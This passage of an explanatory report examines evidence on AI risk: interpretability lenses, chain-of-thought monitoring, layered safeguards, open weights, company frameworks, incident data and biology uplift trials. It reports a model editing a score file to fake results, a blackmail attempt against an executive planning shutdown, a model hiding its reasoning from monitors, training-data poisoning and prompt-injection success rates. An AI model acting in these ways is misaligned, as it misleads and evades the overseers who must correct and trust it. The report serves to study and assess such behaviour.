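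The lens also picked up signs of misbehaviour. In an audit before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. As the model typed the false values, the lens showed "manipulation". In a model that researchers had trained to sabotage code, the lens showed "secretly" and "fraud" even at the start of answers to ordinary programming requests.

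In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an opportunity to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, but it didn't attempt this in any of 180 runs. By the rule of thumb for repeated failures, that result alone would have suggested a rate below about 1.7%. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or 7%. The 180 runs used only six prompts, so they weren't really independent, and suppressing these patterns may have affected more than the model's awareness of the test. But the experiment revealed a tendency that ordinary testing had missed.

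The lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary. Its readings from the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and some of the words it produces from later layers make no sense to the researchers. Many computations also bypass the part of the model that the lens reads. When the researchers gave a model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model identified the language as French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

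Well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the lens in the same way, so Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring with it is sufficient. They found signs of the planted flaw in both model organisms they examined. However, two out of two is compatible with a detection rate of 22%, and they already knew what the flaws were. In a better test, investigators would use the lens without knowing which models have a flaw.

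Anthropic studied its own models, but it released the code, and the Hugging Face article *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

### The chain of thought as a second window

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Anyone with access to it can read it without special tools, and another AI model can search it for signs of misbehaviour. Bengio and colleagues call this an effective way to spot flaws in a model's reasoning, but warn that it can be unreliable. If developers train a model to write harmless-looking reasoning, it can learn to write misleading reasoning instead, and the developers could lose their evidence of a problem without fixing it.

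A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Researchers can test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor prefers option B. If the hint changes the model's answer but the chain of thought never mentions it, the chain of thought has left out part of what produced the answer. Researchers can also change the chain of thought or cut it short before the model answers. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the full original chain of thought to reach it.

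A model that passes these tests may still give incomplete reasoning. For example, it might mention the hint but leave out another influence that nobody tested. If a model fails the second test, its text may still be true, since someone who already knows an answer can explain it correctly.

The Jacobian lens provides direct evidence that models can reason without writing their reasoning down. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "nine" and then "seven", but the copied text contained no arithmetic. In another case, when Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results, the lens showed "fake" and "injection", but the model's reply didn't mention the results.

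Longer reasoning is harder for a model to hide. A standard model passes information through a fixed number of layers before it produces each piece of text. If a problem needs more steps than those layers allow, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. This is a good reason to expect a chain of thought to be most informative about long, complicated plans, although that depends on how developers build their models.

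On 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well someone can detect misbehaviour from the available evidence, here mainly the model's chain of thought. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include incriminating information. The company's more detailed model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial". Forkast reports that a measure of the model's control over its chain of thought rose from 16.1% to 60.9%.

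OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection. It saw no evidence that Astra concealed messages in ordinary-looking text. It also considers Astra better aligned than Sol, partly because Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. This comparison is less reassuring if the flags came from a monitor that reads the chain of thought, because a model that reveals less there would get fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

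Some of the concern is about Astra's looped transformer design, which sends the model's internal state through the same layers several times before it writes anything. This lets it do more reasoning without text. Forkast links this design to the less legible reasoning. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were mainly worried that other companies might copy the technique and take it further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. They did not necessarily think it had made Astra itself harder to monitor, so the cause of the decline is still uncertain.

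Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. Pachocki had already co-authored a 2025 paper that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

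OpenAI concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. Methods that read activations are an obvious candidate because they don't need the model to write anything. It is still an open question how well existing methods would work on a looped model.

### Does assurance require looking inside?

Doctors prescribe some medicines whose mechanisms are poorly understood, because trials have shown what the medicines do. By the same reasoning, good behavioural evidence and several layers of safeguards could be enough to approve an AI system without fully understanding how it works. One participant in the discussion with Marks thought methods that don't look inside a model often explain its behaviour well enough today, though this might not last.

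The comparison with medicine works for harms that are common enough to count and don't depend on whether a model can tell it is being tested. For example, a hospital can measure how often a system misreads scans without knowing why. The comparison works less well for rare, catastrophic behaviour because a model, unlike a medicine, may recognise a test and act differently. Marks thinks interpretability is most useful for a related problem, where nobody has the data to separate the reasoning they want from reasoning they don't. For example, a model that tells people what they already believe gives the same answers as an honest model whenever those people are right.

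Mathematical proof could in theory provide stronger assurance than either approach. But Bengio and colleagues note that current proofs assume a model will be used under the conditions in which it was tested, and that the methods do not scale to large models.

Imperfect interpretability can still add useful evidence. The invented model from earlier has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and passing a behavioural test doesn't change that because the model always recognises the test. An internal check that never raises a false alarm could lower this chance. If the check detects 90% of dangerous models, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If it detects only 22%, a clean result lowers it to about 8%.

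A worrying result is more useful than a clean one, especially if changing the pattern researchers found inside the model also changes the model's behaviour. A regulator could reasonably delay a release because of such a result, but it should not accept a clean result as proof of safety until someone has measured how much the method misses.

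## How much risk safeguards and risk management remove

Nobody can yet certify a model as safe by examining its computation, so developers add safeguards and publish plans for managing the remaining risk. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) concluded that many technical methods reduce risk but cannot prove a system safe. By 2026 there were more methods and some better results, but Bengio and colleagues still describe the evidence on how well they work in practice as limited.

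Most published figures on safeguards are attack success rates, which measure how often testers get a model to do something it should refuse. To estimate how much harm safeguards prevent, we would also need to know how many people try to misuse the model, how persistent they are, and whether they could get the same help elsewhere.

The share of requests a safeguard blocks does not measure how much harm it prevents. Suppose a safeguard blocks 99% of requests for help with a crime, turning away 990 of 1,000 people. If those 990 were only curious, and the ten who got through were the only ones able to act, it prevented nothing. With the same block rate, it prevented a great deal if many of the 990 would have gone ahead but gave up after a refusal.

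### Training data

The earliest safeguard is to remove dangerous material from a model's training data. Researchers can then test how poorly the model performs in the filtered field and whether further training can restore the ability. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that filtering can prevent harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added later. Filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge, such as those needed to develop a weapon, than for narrow behaviours, such as writing offensive text.

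These results come from controlled experiments, and filtering the data for a leading model is harder. The datasets are too large for people to check, automatic filters make mistakes, and the same virology paper may help both a vaccine developer and an attacker. Filtering also removes knowledge only from the model, so how much harm it prevents depends on how hard that knowledge is to find in a library or online.

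In the second Key Update, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) describe research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data made a model produce undesired outputs in response to particular prompts. In a training set of a billion documents, that would be one in four million, so a filter could miss all of them with almost no effect on its overall accuracy.

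Developers can also try to remove a dangerous ability after training, which researchers call unlearning. The Key Update reports that people have reversed unlearning by training the model on fewer than 100 examples. A model that fails every question about a dangerous subject may therefore still contain the knowledge in suppressed form, and testers can't tell from its answers whether the knowledge is gone.

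### Safety training

Developers next train the model to behave well, usually by having people rate its outputs and rewarding the model for those they like. This measures approval, which is an imperfect guide to good behaviour. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that praises a user's haiku without mentioning that the poem has the wrong number of syllables. The user may well rate that answer highly.

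In adversarial training, developers attack their own model and train it to resist. This works against attacks they have thought of, but outsiders keep finding others. One crowd-sourced project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. That number shows how many weaknesses remained, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of failed attacks.

The 2026 edition includes success rates for prompt injection, its term for inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards. Developers reported these rates for major models released between May 2024 and August 2025. The rates have fallen, but attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time.

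The number of tries makes a large difference to the headline. If every try has the same chance p of success and the tries are independent, then

1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.5

which gives p ≈ 6.7%. A company could truthfully describe this model as resisting 93% of attacks or as failing half the time. With 100 tries, an attacker would succeed with probability 99.9%.

The tries may not be independent, however. At the other extreme, attackers might always be able to achieve half of their goals and never the other half, so the success rate would be 50% after 100 tries, the same as after ten. The published figure is compatible with both cases. Companies could narrow this gap by reporting success rates after one, ten and 100 tries.

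A measured success rate would describe only the attackers and languages in the test. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which chatbots took harmful actions more often in languages that were scarce in their training data, as many languages of the Global South are. A success rate measured in English could make a model look much safer than it is for speakers of those languages.

### Filters and monitoring

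Filters work outside the model and block suspicious requests or responses. Bengio and colleagues call them very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, though they need extra computing power and some attacks get past them. Filters can err by letting harmful requests through or by blocking harmless ones. We need both error rates to judge a filter, since one that blocks everything would let no harmful requests through. Companies also have a commercial reason to loosen a filter that annoys customers, so the filter tested in a study may be stricter than the one used in a product.

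Companies can also monitor a model's internal activity, its chain of thought and the behaviour of its users. They can require a person's approval for high-stakes decisions. But people tend to trust AI systems more than they should, and nobody can review every reply in a chat service with millions of users. A restricted environment, or sandbox, limits the harm an agent can do but also prevents some useful work.

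Tests before deployment can miss failures that appear when agents work for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that a limited group inside the company was using. The group saw new kinds of failure that the tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests, worked on the model's behaviour, and added monitoring of an agent's whole sequence of actions.

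OpenAI found that improvements on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use. The 2026 edition has very little evidence like this, linking a laboratory result to what happens afterwards. But OpenAI was reporting on its own product, and tests built from past incidents cover only failures that somebody has noticed.

After release, watermarks, file metadata and detectors can help people trace AI-generated content. According to the Key Update, relatively simple changes to a file can remove, forge or weaken these signals. Laboratory detection rates also leave out content from tools that never add a watermark. Tracing mostly helps investigators identify which system was involved after harm has occurred, so its value is difficult to express as a share of harm prevented.

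### What several layers add up to

Every safeguard has weaknesses, so developers combine several, a strategy called defence-in-depth. Bengio and colleagues describe it as "layers of independent safeguards". How well it works depends largely on whether the layers really are independent.

Take two layers that each stop 90% of harmful attempts. The share that gets past both is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

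Suppose two layers of safeguards each stop 90% of attempts. If their failures are independent, 1% of attempts get past both (0.1 × 0.1). If half of the attempts that pass the first layer also pass the second, 5% get through (0.1 × 0.5). If all of them do, the second layer adds nothing and 10% get through. Testing the layers separately can't distinguish these cases, because each layer stops 90% of attempts in all three.

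The difference grows when people can keep trying. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. At 5% per attempt, that chance is 99.4%. An attacker reaches an even chance of success after 69 attempts at 1% and after 14 at 5%.

Safeguard failures are likely to overlap. If a company trains its model and its filters on similar examples, all of them may mishandle an unfamiliar request. Attackers can also target several layers at once, and the Key Update cites research in which multiple layers were vulnerable to attacks designed to break each one. Bengio and colleagues compare defence-in-depth to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing against infectious disease, but attackers, unlike viruses, can study the defences before they attack.

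Measuring the overlap is technically simple. A tester could send 1,000 harmful requests through the first layer, take the 100 or so that pass, and count how many also pass the second. About ten would suggest that the layers fail independently, and about 50 would suggest a serious overlap. Neither the 2026 edition nor the Key Update appears to give such a figure for any product. Companies may worry that publishing one would help attackers, but they could share it with a regulator. The larger problem is that the result would hold only for those requests, and a skilled attacker would choose different ones.

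Closing users' accounts is a valuable layer because it limits the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 1%, and after each failure there is a 10% chance that the company notices and bans the user. The probability that the user ever succeeds is then

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 9%

compared with 63% for 100 unrestricted attempts. But if the user can open ten accounts, the probability rises to 62%, almost as high as with no bans at all. The benefit depends on how well the company checks identities, which an attack success rate doesn't measure.

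Layered safeguards also reduce some risks less than others. Bengio and colleagues expect them to help mainly with accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, but a filter can do little about job losses caused by a system that works as intended.

### What open-weight release changes

When a developer publishes a model's weights, users can bypass most of these layers. They can run the model on their own computers without a filter, and no company can close their accounts. They can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take down a dangerous model, which deters casual users, but copies remain elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

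Some of the harm is well documented. According to the Key Update, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

Some people argue that releasing a model's weights openly calls for more caution than releasing a closed model, because it can't be undone. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can restrict access the same day. Since tests often miss abilities, a developer is likely to release open weights with an undetected dangerous ability sooner or later.

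People who stress access and competition argue that training a leading model costs so much that, without published weights, only a few companies could build on such models or study them in full. Open weights let researchers look for flaws, let hospitals keep patient data on their own machines, and let developers adapt models to languages that large companies neglect. People who hold this view also argue that many open models are too weak to be dangerous, so strict rules for all of them would lose these benefits for little extra safety.

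Both sides can accept all of these facts. They mostly disagree about what to compare a release with. The usual proposal is to judge its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. This favours openness whenever something similar is already available. It seems fair to each developer, but each release is compared with a baseline that includes the risk added by earlier ones, so small increases can add up. If every new model adds 5% to the existing risk, each developer can say that its contribution is small, but the risk will have doubled after 15 releases.

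A second disagreement is about timing. The best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, according to estimates in the 2026 edition. If that holds for dangerous abilities too, safeguards on a closed model mainly delay misuse until an open model catches up. A year's delay could be very useful, but only if people use it to prepare, for example by fixing software vulnerabilities. Supporters of restrictions can reply that the delay is short only because other developers choose to publish their weights.

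A better test for open models is to remove the safeguards first, because this measures what a determined user might end up with. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it reported that versions it had deliberately retrained for harmful purposes still did not reach its threshold for high capability. But the result depends on how skilfully OpenAI did the retraining, and the weights will remain available as other people's methods improve. Bengio and colleagues list the real-world effectiveness of protections against tampering as a key evidence gap.

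Closed models could also lose their outer layers of safeguards if somebody stole the weights. There was no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but research suggests that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. A thief would obtain a more capable model than any released openly.

### Societal resilience

Some protections don't depend on the model. One is societal resilience, the ability of institutions and communities to resist harm, keep working while it occurs, recover, and adapt afterwards. Against a biological attack, for example, companies that make DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, health services can run early-warning networks, and governments can stockpile vaccines.

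Measures such as screening DNA orders should fail for different reasons from a chatbot's safeguards, because a prompt that deceives a model does not deceive the company screening the order. If screening independently stopped 90% of the cases that get past the model's two layers of safeguards in the earlier example, the share that gets through would fall from 5% to 0.5%. Screening would help equally against misuse of closed and open models.

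The International AI Safety Report found little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work against AI-related harm. Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are relatively mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage. Much of the evidence for resilience measures comes from other fields, such as disaster planning.

That evidence suggests testing one measure at a time can be misleading. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights remained delayed because employees could not get to work by road or rail. Similarly, a vaccine stockpile could pass every inspection and still be useless if the clinics that distribute it have lost their computer systems.

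Surveys are a poor substitute for measuring performance. The 2026 edition includes a World Economic Forum survey of 409 people in 57 countries on preparedness for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Their answers show how prepared people feel, which may have little to do with how well a power grid would withstand an attack.

AI can improve resilience too. Google's Big Sleep, an agent that looks for unknown software flaws, reportedly stopped an attempt to exploit one in 2025. But attackers could use the same ability, so whether defenders gain overall depends on who finds the flaws first and how quickly companies fix them. According to one study, attackers already have the advantage in biology, and AI may increase it.

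Bengio and colleagues write that investment in resilience is small compared with investment in AI. Most of their examples support this. The UK AI Security Institute offered grants totalling up to £4 million and OpenAI committed $50 million, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. But they also list a $25 billion pledge by the OpenAI Foundation, which is almost three-quarters of that private investment. Their conclusion could be right or badly wrong depending on how much of the pledge will go to resilience, which is unpublished, because the pledge covers other causes too.

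### Company frameworks and thresholds

To decide which safeguards a model needs, companies often begin with threat modelling, a structured attempt to work out how harm could happen. For a cyberattack, this means identifying who might attack, what steps they would take and where AI could help. Companies then choose capability thresholds for the if-then commitments in their Frontier AI Safety Frameworks.

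METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea of these frameworks to METR's own 2023 work and counts twelve of them. The Key Update also names twelve companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. More than half announced their frameworks in 2025.

According to METR, the frameworks' stated purpose is to keep risk at an acceptable level. But they define their levels in very different ways, as these examples from the 2026 edition show.

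| Company | What sets the level | Response at the higher levels |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Whether a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm or create new ones | Adds safeguards, or halts development until they meet a stricter standard |
| Meta | Moderate, high or critical risk | Does not release a high-risk model, and stops developing a critical one |
| xAI | Scores on public benchmarks for dangerous capabilities | Heightens safeguards for scenarios such as large-scale violence |
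| Magic | Scores on capability benchmarks | Runs further tests and adds protections, or halts development |
| Nvidia | A model risk score from 1 to 5 | Requires a detailed assessment and approval by an independent committee |

None of the twelve frameworks provides a tested estimate of the risk that remains after the precautions. Most thresholds describe what a model can do, but risk also depends on how likely someone is to use that ability and how much damage would follow. Magic and xAI use numbers, but these are benchmark scores. Cohere considers the likelihood and severity of harm, which is closer to risk, but sorts them into categories from low to very high. Frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits that regulators use in aviation and nuclear power.

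Many frameworks require reassessing the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, often with the help of a red team, a group that searches for weaknesses. Finding no weaknesses doesn't show that the risk is low, because the results depend on who is on the team, how many rounds of attack it carries out and what access it has. No established mechanism exists for checking a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before it releases the model.

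Outsiders don't have much evidence from after release either about how much risk these measures remove. The Key Update cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that report on their risk management. Few of them systematically checked whether their documented controls corresponded to real outcomes.

A framework also reduces risk only if the company follows it. One study found that companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly. They did best on measures such as watermarking and worst on securing model weights, perhaps because strong security is much more expensive.

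Companies can also change their safety commitments. The 2026 edition describes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced three weeks after the edition appeared. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. An estimate of remaining risk based on the old policy would have had to assume that Anthropic would keep its pledge despite competition.

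In August 2026, OpenAI said that its safety rules were out of date and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The run resumed on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September, the company classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber capabilities. It began releasing the model two days later, but limited its strongest cyber abilities to a small group.

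The framework had practical effects, including delays and restricted access. But OpenAI set the threshold, ran the process and judged that the new safeguards were good enough. We can't tell from this episode whether the safeguards reduced the chance of a serious attack by a tenth or by nine-tenths.

Governments have begun to write similar requirements into law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses and reduces the risks covered by California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Calculating whether a particular model exceeds such a threshold is much harder than writing the threshold into law.

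### Can anyone calculate the remaining risk?

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that nobody agrees on what that means. Their paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts and focuses on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and some forms of loss of control.

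They compare two methods. One breaks an attack scenario into parts and multiplies them:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 200 attempts a year, each with a 2% chance of success and causing $5 million of damage if it succeeds, give an expected loss of $20 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 300 and the chance of success to 4%, the expected loss rises by $40 million to $60 million. In practice, experts use a model's benchmark scores to estimate how it would change the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage, and a computer combines the uncertainty ranges of their estimates.

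The other method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. It shows how one factor, such as a defence, changes the likelihood of another. However, the number of probabilities experts must supply can grow exponentially as the network becomes more complex, and a standard network can't represent feedback, such as attackers responding to a new defence.

Each method comes from a team that includes an author of the workshop paper. One of these authors, Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, also led a chapter of the 2026 edition. The paper still openly discusses problems with both methods, and several of these problems resemble that of overlapping safeguards.

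Most current models assume that their parameters are independent, although this is "rarely justified". A system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the others too. Suppose an attack has five steps and experts give each a 50% chance of success with AI. Multiplying them gives 0.5^5, or about 3%. But perhaps the 50% reflects doubt about how capable the model is, with an even chance that it succeeds at each step 90% of the time or only 10% of the time. The chance of completing all five steps is then

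0.5 × 0.9^5 + 0.5 × 0.1^5 ≈ 30%

This is almost ten times as high, with the same average for every step. Modellers could include the relationships between parameters, but five parameters have ten pairs and ten parameters have 45, and there is little data on any pair.

Workshop participants also warned that many risk estimates may be lower bounds, because a risk model covers only the scenarios its authors chose. A lower bound is still useful for comparing precautions, but it can't show that a system's risk is below a legal limit, since the missing scenarios might raise the risk above it.

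Checking the results is even harder because the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, whereas an insurer can compare a flood model with records of past floods. Even for ordinary cyberattacks, damage estimates vary widely between sources, and incident records rarely show what AI contributed. Attacks carried out without AI are also becoming harder to identify, so researchers are losing the baseline for measuring AI's effect. They may have to recruit people and compare how well they perform with and without AI.

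Some researchers estimate AI risk using language models instead of human experts, who are scarce and expensive. The estimates have been plausible, but this method relies on AI to judge the danger of AI, and a biased model could distort the results in ways that are hard to notice.

Jackson and colleagues suggest partial checks instead. Modellers can vary one input at a time to see which assumptions matter, or build several models and compare them, as climate scientists do. Two models may give different estimates of the expected damage in dollars but rank one precaution above another in the same way. That shared ranking would be enough to help a company decide which precaution to fund, though it could also come from a mistake common to both models.

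### Safety cases

Developers can also use a safety case to set out their reasons for releasing a model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other industries, including aviation and nuclear engineering, have long used safety cases, and several AI companies refer to them in their frameworks.

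A safety case makes it easier to see where an argument is weak. A company might claim that its model won't help a novice build a weapon because safety training, an input filter and an output filter would all have to fail first. A safety case for this claim needs evidence that each layer works and that the layers fail independently. A reviewer can then ask for the evidence of independence, which the company could leave out if it only listed its safeguards.

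Jackson and colleagues see safety cases as complementing risk models, which could supply the probabilities that a safety case needs. A safety case isn't designed to cover every possible risk or calculate the likelihood of harm. A well-organised safety case can still rest on a poor test, such as one that the model identifies as a test.

Outside review may help, because reviewers can find steps in a safety case that the company's own staff took for granted. In July 2026 SaferAI published a paper on lessons from an external review of a Google DeepMind safety case about "scheming inability", the claim that a model is unable to scheme against the people overseeing it. Reviewers of such a case still have to judge whether a model lacks an ability, which no existing test can establish with high confidence.

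## Data on harms and developers that is missing

To estimate the harm from AI, researchers need to know how often people misuse it, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. For most of the risks in the International AI Safety Report, nobody has reliable figures for all three. Some would have to come from surveys or crime records, and others from the companies that build and run the models.

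### Why incident databases can't give a rate

Incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, collect cases in which AI has reportedly caused harm. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), these two contain only what somebody has published or volunteered.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six filters that a case must pass to appear in a public database. The table applies them to an invented fraud in which a criminal clones the voice of a woman's son and asks her for money.

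| Filter | How the case could drop out |
|---|---|
| Detection | She never finds out that the caller wasn't her son |
| Attribution | She assumes that a human impostor imitated him |
| Recording | Nobody writes down what happened |
| Disclosure and reporting | She is embarrassed and tells no one |
| Capture | A local paper covers the story, but the database doesn't follow that paper |
| Scope | The database's definition of an AI incident excludes it |

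Because the losses multiply, only one case in 64 reaches the database if half get through each filter. If journalists become more interested and victims better informed, so that 60% get through each filter, the share that reaches the database rises from 1.6% to 4.7%. The database then records three times as many frauds, even though criminals have committed no more.

The rise in the OECD's monthly count since 2021 therefore can't show how much abuse has grown. The count could even fall while fraud grew. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, listeners mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. As clones improve, fewer victims will realise that a criminal used AI, and the count will miss more cases.

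The people who run and supply the databases also affect the numbers. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that incident data usually reflect reporting behaviour more than how often something happens. In the AI Incident Database, a single prolific volunteer often submits many of the news reports attached to an incident. One such volunteer described stopping when new articles added nothing interesting or when time ran out. Reviewers classify the cases by hand, and *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that they do so inconsistently. In its list of the companies behind the most incidents, "unknown" ranked fourth, ahead of Amazon and OpenAI.

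A rate also needs a denominator, the number of people or uses that could have led to harm. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 200 million to 700 million in about a year. If incidents involving it had doubled over that period, incidents per user would have fallen by more than 40%. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) linked OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, a finding that is hard to interpret for the same reason. OpenAI's products may be more dangerous, or it may have more users or more journalists watching it. For fake intimate images, even the choice of denominator is unclear, because anyone whose photographs can be found could be a victim, and most victims may never have used the software.

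Statisticians can sometimes estimate a hidden total by comparing two incomplete lists. Suppose one database has 300 cases, another has 200, and 60 cases appear in both. The second database contains 20% of the cases in the first, so if the two were compiled independently, it probably contains about 20% of all cases, which would make the total about 1,000. But the main AI databases rely on much the same news coverage. A famous case is likely to be in both and an obscure one in neither, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. The estimate also leaves out cases that no journalist could hear about.

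Incident data almost certainly leaves out some harms. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) used two databases that define an incident as a single event, which excludes damage that builds up over months. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and had the same problem with emotional dependence and subtle persuasion. All 1,331 came from adult sources, such as journalists, regulators or people involved in lawsuits, and none included a child's own account.

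Incident databases are still good evidence that a harm exists and of how it happens. A few well-documented cases are enough to show a government that criminals use cloned voices, but it needs an estimate of how often this happens to decide how many police officers to assign to the problem.

### Fraud and intimate imagery

The International AI Safety Report gives several percentages for AI-generated sexual content, but most of them don't measure how many people are harmed. One study estimated that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic, but that percentage doesn't show how many such videos exist. Another found that 15% of UK adults had seen deepfake pornographic images, but the number of viewers is a poor measure of harm. Millions of people can see one fake image of a celebrity, while a fake that a schoolboy makes of a classmate may do more damage even if only 20 people see it.

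The 10-country survey that found a rate of 2.2% comes much closer. It had more than 16,000 respondents, so 2.2% is about 350 people. If the sample was random, the sampling error is only about 0.2 percentage points either way, but surveys about rare events are very sensitive to wrong answers. If just 1% of unaffected people said yes by mistake, nearly half of those 350 would not be victims. Victims who don't know they were affected, or don't say so, lower the figure.

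For fraud, there isn't even a comparable figure. Researchers could survey people about money lost to scams, but many victims wouldn't know whether the scammer used AI. Banks and police forces could examine a random sample of fraud cases, including any recordings, and estimate the share that involved AI. This would cost more than counting news stories and would still miss unreported fraud. But repeating it every year with the same method would show a trend, which is what governments most need.

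The data gaps are largest for harms that victims have the most reason to hide. Bengio and colleagues find little agreement among experts about the prevalence of AI-enabled extortion or of AI-generated child sexual abuse material in schools. One of the studies they cite on fake intimate images in schools interviewed 17 American educators. Such interviews can show what educators worry about, but not how many schools have the problem.

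### What a biology trial can exclude

There are no known biological attacks that AI made possible, so instead of counting attacks, researchers try to measure uplift, or how much better people perform a task with AI. In an uplift trial, they randomly give some participants access to AI and ask everyone to do the same tasks. Random assignment makes the groups similar in other ways, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the AI. The tasks have to be harmless substitutes for weapons work, since actual weapons work could break national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention.

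The largest public trial of this kind, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), came out 15 days after the 2026 edition. Its 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together model how scientists produce a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to choose their own materials from a list that included useless ones.

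One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). These numbers are too small to show that AI doesn't help, since one more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal.

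Hong and colleagues expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The tasks were much harder than expected, so the trial had little statistical power (the probability of detecting a real effect). If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

The researchers combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI lowering the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubling it. The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

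Other results point to a modest benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 68.8% of its members successfully grew cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group. It did no better at assembling DNA, where the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows how to handle cells better than text does.

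The trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models tripled a typical novice's chance of success at tasks like these, but it does not rule out a doubling. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Participants had four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to examine. A determined criminal could practise for longer. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so even completing every task would not have shown that a novice could do the whole project alone.

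The models have also improved since the trial. GPT-5 became available on day 28, and models newer than Claude Opus 4.1 came out too late to be included. Tests on computers have given different results from the trial. In a 2026 study described in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on eight sets of tasks as novices with only the internet. It's unclear how much of that advantage would carry over to a laboratory, where people also need manual skill.

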